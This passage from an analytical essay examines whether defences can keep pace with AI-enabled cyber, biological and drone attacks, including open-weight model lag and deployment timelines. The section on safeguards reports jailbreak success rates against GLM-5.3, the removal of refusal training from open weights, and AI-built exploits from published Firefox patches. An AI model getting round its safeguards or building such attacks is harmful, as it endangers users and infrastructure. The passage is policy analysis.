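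The objection is a good reason to doubt that defensive inventions will keep the peace between great powers. It matters much less for criminals and terrorists, because it is clear who the defender is and a hospital that patches its computers does not provoke anyone. Buterin's proposal is therefore more convincing as a defence against criminals and terrorists than against states.

### Whether defences deter

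Advocates of defensive technology often expect it to discourage attacks as well as stop them. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in contrast to deterrence by punishment. It requires attackers to know about the defence and believe it works, which is difficult to achieve when nobody has yet tested the defence in a real attack.

If a successful attack would gain a criminal $100,000, and attempting it costs $30,000, including the risk of arrest, the attack is worth trying when the criminal thinks it has more than a 30% chance of success. A defence that cuts the true chance to 28% should deter the criminal, but one who believes the chance is still 60% will go ahead. The defence still stops 72% of such attacks, but it does not reduce the number attempted.

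Defenders can try to prove that a system works by publishing test results, but those results may show attackers where it is weak. Published official reviews have raised so many doubts about BioWatch, the American air-sampling system, that a well-informed terrorist would have little reason to fear it. A state with an intelligence service might read such reviews closely, while a lone attacker may not know that the system exists.

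Deterrence also works poorly when the attacker can easily switch to something else, as the hijackers of the 1970s did. AI is a general-purpose tool, so an attacker who gives up on one method can use the same model to look for another. The hidden Lojack transmitters deterred car thieves, but those thieves stole repeatedly and feared arrest. It is safer to value a new defence only for the attacks it would stop, and to treat any deterrence as a bonus.

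### The argument from history

Other sceptics think both sides exaggerate, because the balance between attack and defence has rarely moved much. Estimates of the worldwide death rate in war since 1400 mostly fall between about one and 100 a year per 100,000 people, with no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to missiles in that time. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed defences. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

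One proposed explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader has to hold conquered land, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out. A technology that helps either attack or defence therefore changes the relative strength of attackers and defenders less than expected.

The record is a good reason not to predict collapse every time a new tool appears, but a range from one to 100 still allows for very bad decades. The death rate in war also reflects how long societies will keep fighting more than whether attack is easy, since the First World War killed millions while defence had the advantage. The genome figures are weak evidence because reading DNA is much easier than making a pathogen and cheap sequencing is fairly recent.

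The balance between attack and defence in computing can change. In the Second World War, teams of codebreakers could read messages that a great power had encrypted. Today free software can encrypt a private message so well that even governments usually have to get round the encryption instead of breaking it. Companies also limit the money and records they put online to what they think they can protect, so a steady level of loss partly reflects caution and rising spending on security. If losses have stayed steady because people adapted, that record is no reason to expect the same result when people have less time to adapt.

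### Safeguards inside AI models

AI companies can also try to stop their own models from helping attackers. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that check requests and answers, and watch for suspicious accounts, which they can close. How much these safeguards reduce risk depends on their efficacy and their coverage, which is limited to the models that have them.

AI safeguards vary widely in how well they work. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published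 the paper, so the comparison serves its interests.

But the result is plausible, because open weights rule out most safeguards. Once a model runs on other people's computers, the company that made it cannot monitor its use, close a user's account or withdraw a bad release. Training a model to refuse requests still works for ordinary users, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives this explanation and reports that safeguards hardly got in the way of the institute's own tests of two leading open-weight models.

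Attackers can choose their AI model, as they can choose their DNA supplier. Suppose that half of them start with a closed model whose safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and half with an open-weight model whose safeguards stop 20%. The safeguards then stop 55% of first attempts. But if everyone stopped by the closed model then tries the open-weight one, the safeguards stop only 19% of attackers.

Saxe concludes that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams will catch them. Some have done so anyway, including the extortionist and the suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic reported in 2025. Closed-model safeguards therefore catch some careless people, and they let Anthropic and its competitors see what attackers are trying to do. Their larger benefit is that they keep the best models from attackers until an open-weight model catches up. The size of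 this benefit depends on how long that takes.

In biology, safeguards in chatbots also leave out specialised software, such as the openly available protein-design tools that researchers used to test DNA screening.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases a strategy on this delay. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

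She says people often confuse tracking the most advanced AI with stopping people from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as the skill to attack a power grid. A government can track the most advanced AI by watching the few companies able to afford the largest computing clusters. Stopping people from reaching a fixed level of ability gets harder every year because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Similarly, if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank each year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

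Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer to prepare. Many of the preparations she suggests do not involve AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment and planning for recovery from a large cyberattack.

Researchers usually estimate the length of the buffer by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches on a set of tests and counting the months between their releases. AISI did this with 70 short security tasks and with simulated networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The networks have no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also found open-weight models much cheaper to run. One long attempt cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with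 the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. *Open-weight models* collects the estimates that the research group Epoch AI has made since 2025. Two of them come from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* is an independent analysis of 17 sets of tests.

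| Source | Abilities compared | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
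| AISI, on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, on GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. AISI says its setup probably underrates open-weight models slightly, since the institute did not try to get their best performance. The estimates of about half a year for cyber abilities are similar enough to use.

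### The first real test of the buffer

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the launch of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, at first only for selected security partners. Its weights were public by mid-September. At the end of that month, less than six months after Anthropic's announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

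On Lee and Barry's measure, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of early 2026, which would put it slightly behind Mythos Preview. The buffer may therefore have had some weeks left, but the whole buffer was still far shorter than the eight to 14 months from April that Anthropic's June forecast implied.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, argued early in the autumn that little had changed since the release of GLM-5.3, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. He expected existing trouble to accelerate, without a sudden jump in harm. A run of critical software flaws followed in October, nicknamed "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

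Two of the October flaws, together called PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Details leaked before fixes were ready (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Attackers then used the flaws to get password data and login secrets from a European government body, and there were signs that AI agents had done some of the work (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026).

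This does not show that open-weight models caused the October incidents. Defenders had found many of the newly disclosed flaws, and Lambert reads the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that people are responding. Six or seven weeks is also too short to judge his prediction, because companies often discover a break-in months after it happens, as Equifax did.

### Comparing the buffer with the lags

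A buffer of about six months can be set against the time that defences have taken elsewhere.

| Defence | Time it took | Fits in six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for a flaw under attack, where organisations finished the job | Median of 43 days | Yes, but they finished only 26% of flaws |
| Activation lock on iPhones | 3 months to reach almost 80% of phones | Yes |
| Mpox vaccination in Sierra Leone | 106 days from first case to first injection | Only the start of the campaign |
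| Interceptor drones in Ukraine | About 11 months from tests to a fifth of the drones in one large salvo | No |
| Software update for Hyundais and Kias | Almost 2 years to reach 40% of eligible cars | No |
| American DNA screening policy | 2 years and 5 months from the presidential order to full force | No |
| Counter-drone powers for local police | About 7 years after federal agencies got theirs | No |
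| Immobilisers | 8 to 14 years to reach half of all vehicles | No |

The defences that can keep pace with AI-enabled attacks are software updates that one company sends to every device. Defences that need a law, a factory or trained staff take longer, usually by years.

Toner's definition lengthens the buffer because it starts when experts can clearly foresee an ability, which may be well before the ability appears. Defenders then have the warning time plus the time the ability takes to spread. With a year's warning and a six-month gap before it spreads, they would have 18 months, which might be enough to buy equipment but not to pass a law like the SAFER SKIES Act and train the officers. With the same gap, a seven-year process would require six and a half years of warning, and nobody can forecast AI reliably that far ahead.

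The other way to lengthen the buffer is to delay the spread of the newest models. Toner supports keeping them private for a while but opposes an indefinite ban on sharing them. Adding three months to a six-month buffer helps a software company a lot but hardly helps a police force.

Governments can also shorten the lag by doing the slow parts early. American regulators could have inspected the mpox vaccine plant before the 2022 outbreak, and Congress could pass emergency powers before anyone needs them. Toner gives nearly the same advice here as Kapoor and Narayanan, which is to spend on defences now, before anyone can identify the attacks those defences would stop.

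### Attacks for which the buffer is long enough

A half-year head start is probably long enough to protect software whose maker can find its flaws with a better model, repair them, and update every user automatically. Phones, browsers and large cloud services come closest to meeting these conditions. Attackers who later get a similar model will find fewer of the old flaws still open.

Open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before users receive the update that contains it, leaving them exposed in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In one case, visiting a malicious website was enough to expose a user's files. If a $1,000 attack reached 10,000 people, its development would cost ten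 cents per victim.

The buffer does not help here, because the published fix reveals the flaw. Mozilla has to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to less than a model needs to build the attack. Lambert notes that a working exploit is only one step, since the criminal must still get people to visit the website.

Hospitals, small firms and makers of old equipment need more than half a year to patch flaws, and they leave many unpatched. Each new flaw also has to be patched, so an organisation that was up to date in April may be exposed in May. For open-source projects the problem starts earlier, because there are too few volunteers to write the patches.

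The buffer hardly matters for drone attacks. The drone at Leipzig/Halle needed no advanced AI, and cities will need sensors, trained officers and legal powers whether or not open-weight models improve.

Whether defences will keep pace is harder to judge in biology. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement in early 2025 that its models were close to giving meaningful help with this. Based on estimates of general ability, open-weight models would have caught up with those models within a year. The American DNA screening policy takes full effect only in October 2027, more than two and a half years after OpenAI's statement.

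But an attacker needs more than a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, none of which can be downloaded. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and no comparable public measurement exists for biology. The buffer for biological attacks may be years longer than the gap between models. Relying on that would be risky, because the harm from being wrong grows with every round of infection.

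Adaptations can also overlap. If a new dangerous ability appears every six months and society takes two years to adapt to each, it will be working on four at once with the same officials and budgets. Toner concedes that her strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. She also warns that someone could discover a way to make already public models much better at hacking. That would leave no buffer, because nobody can recall the copies.
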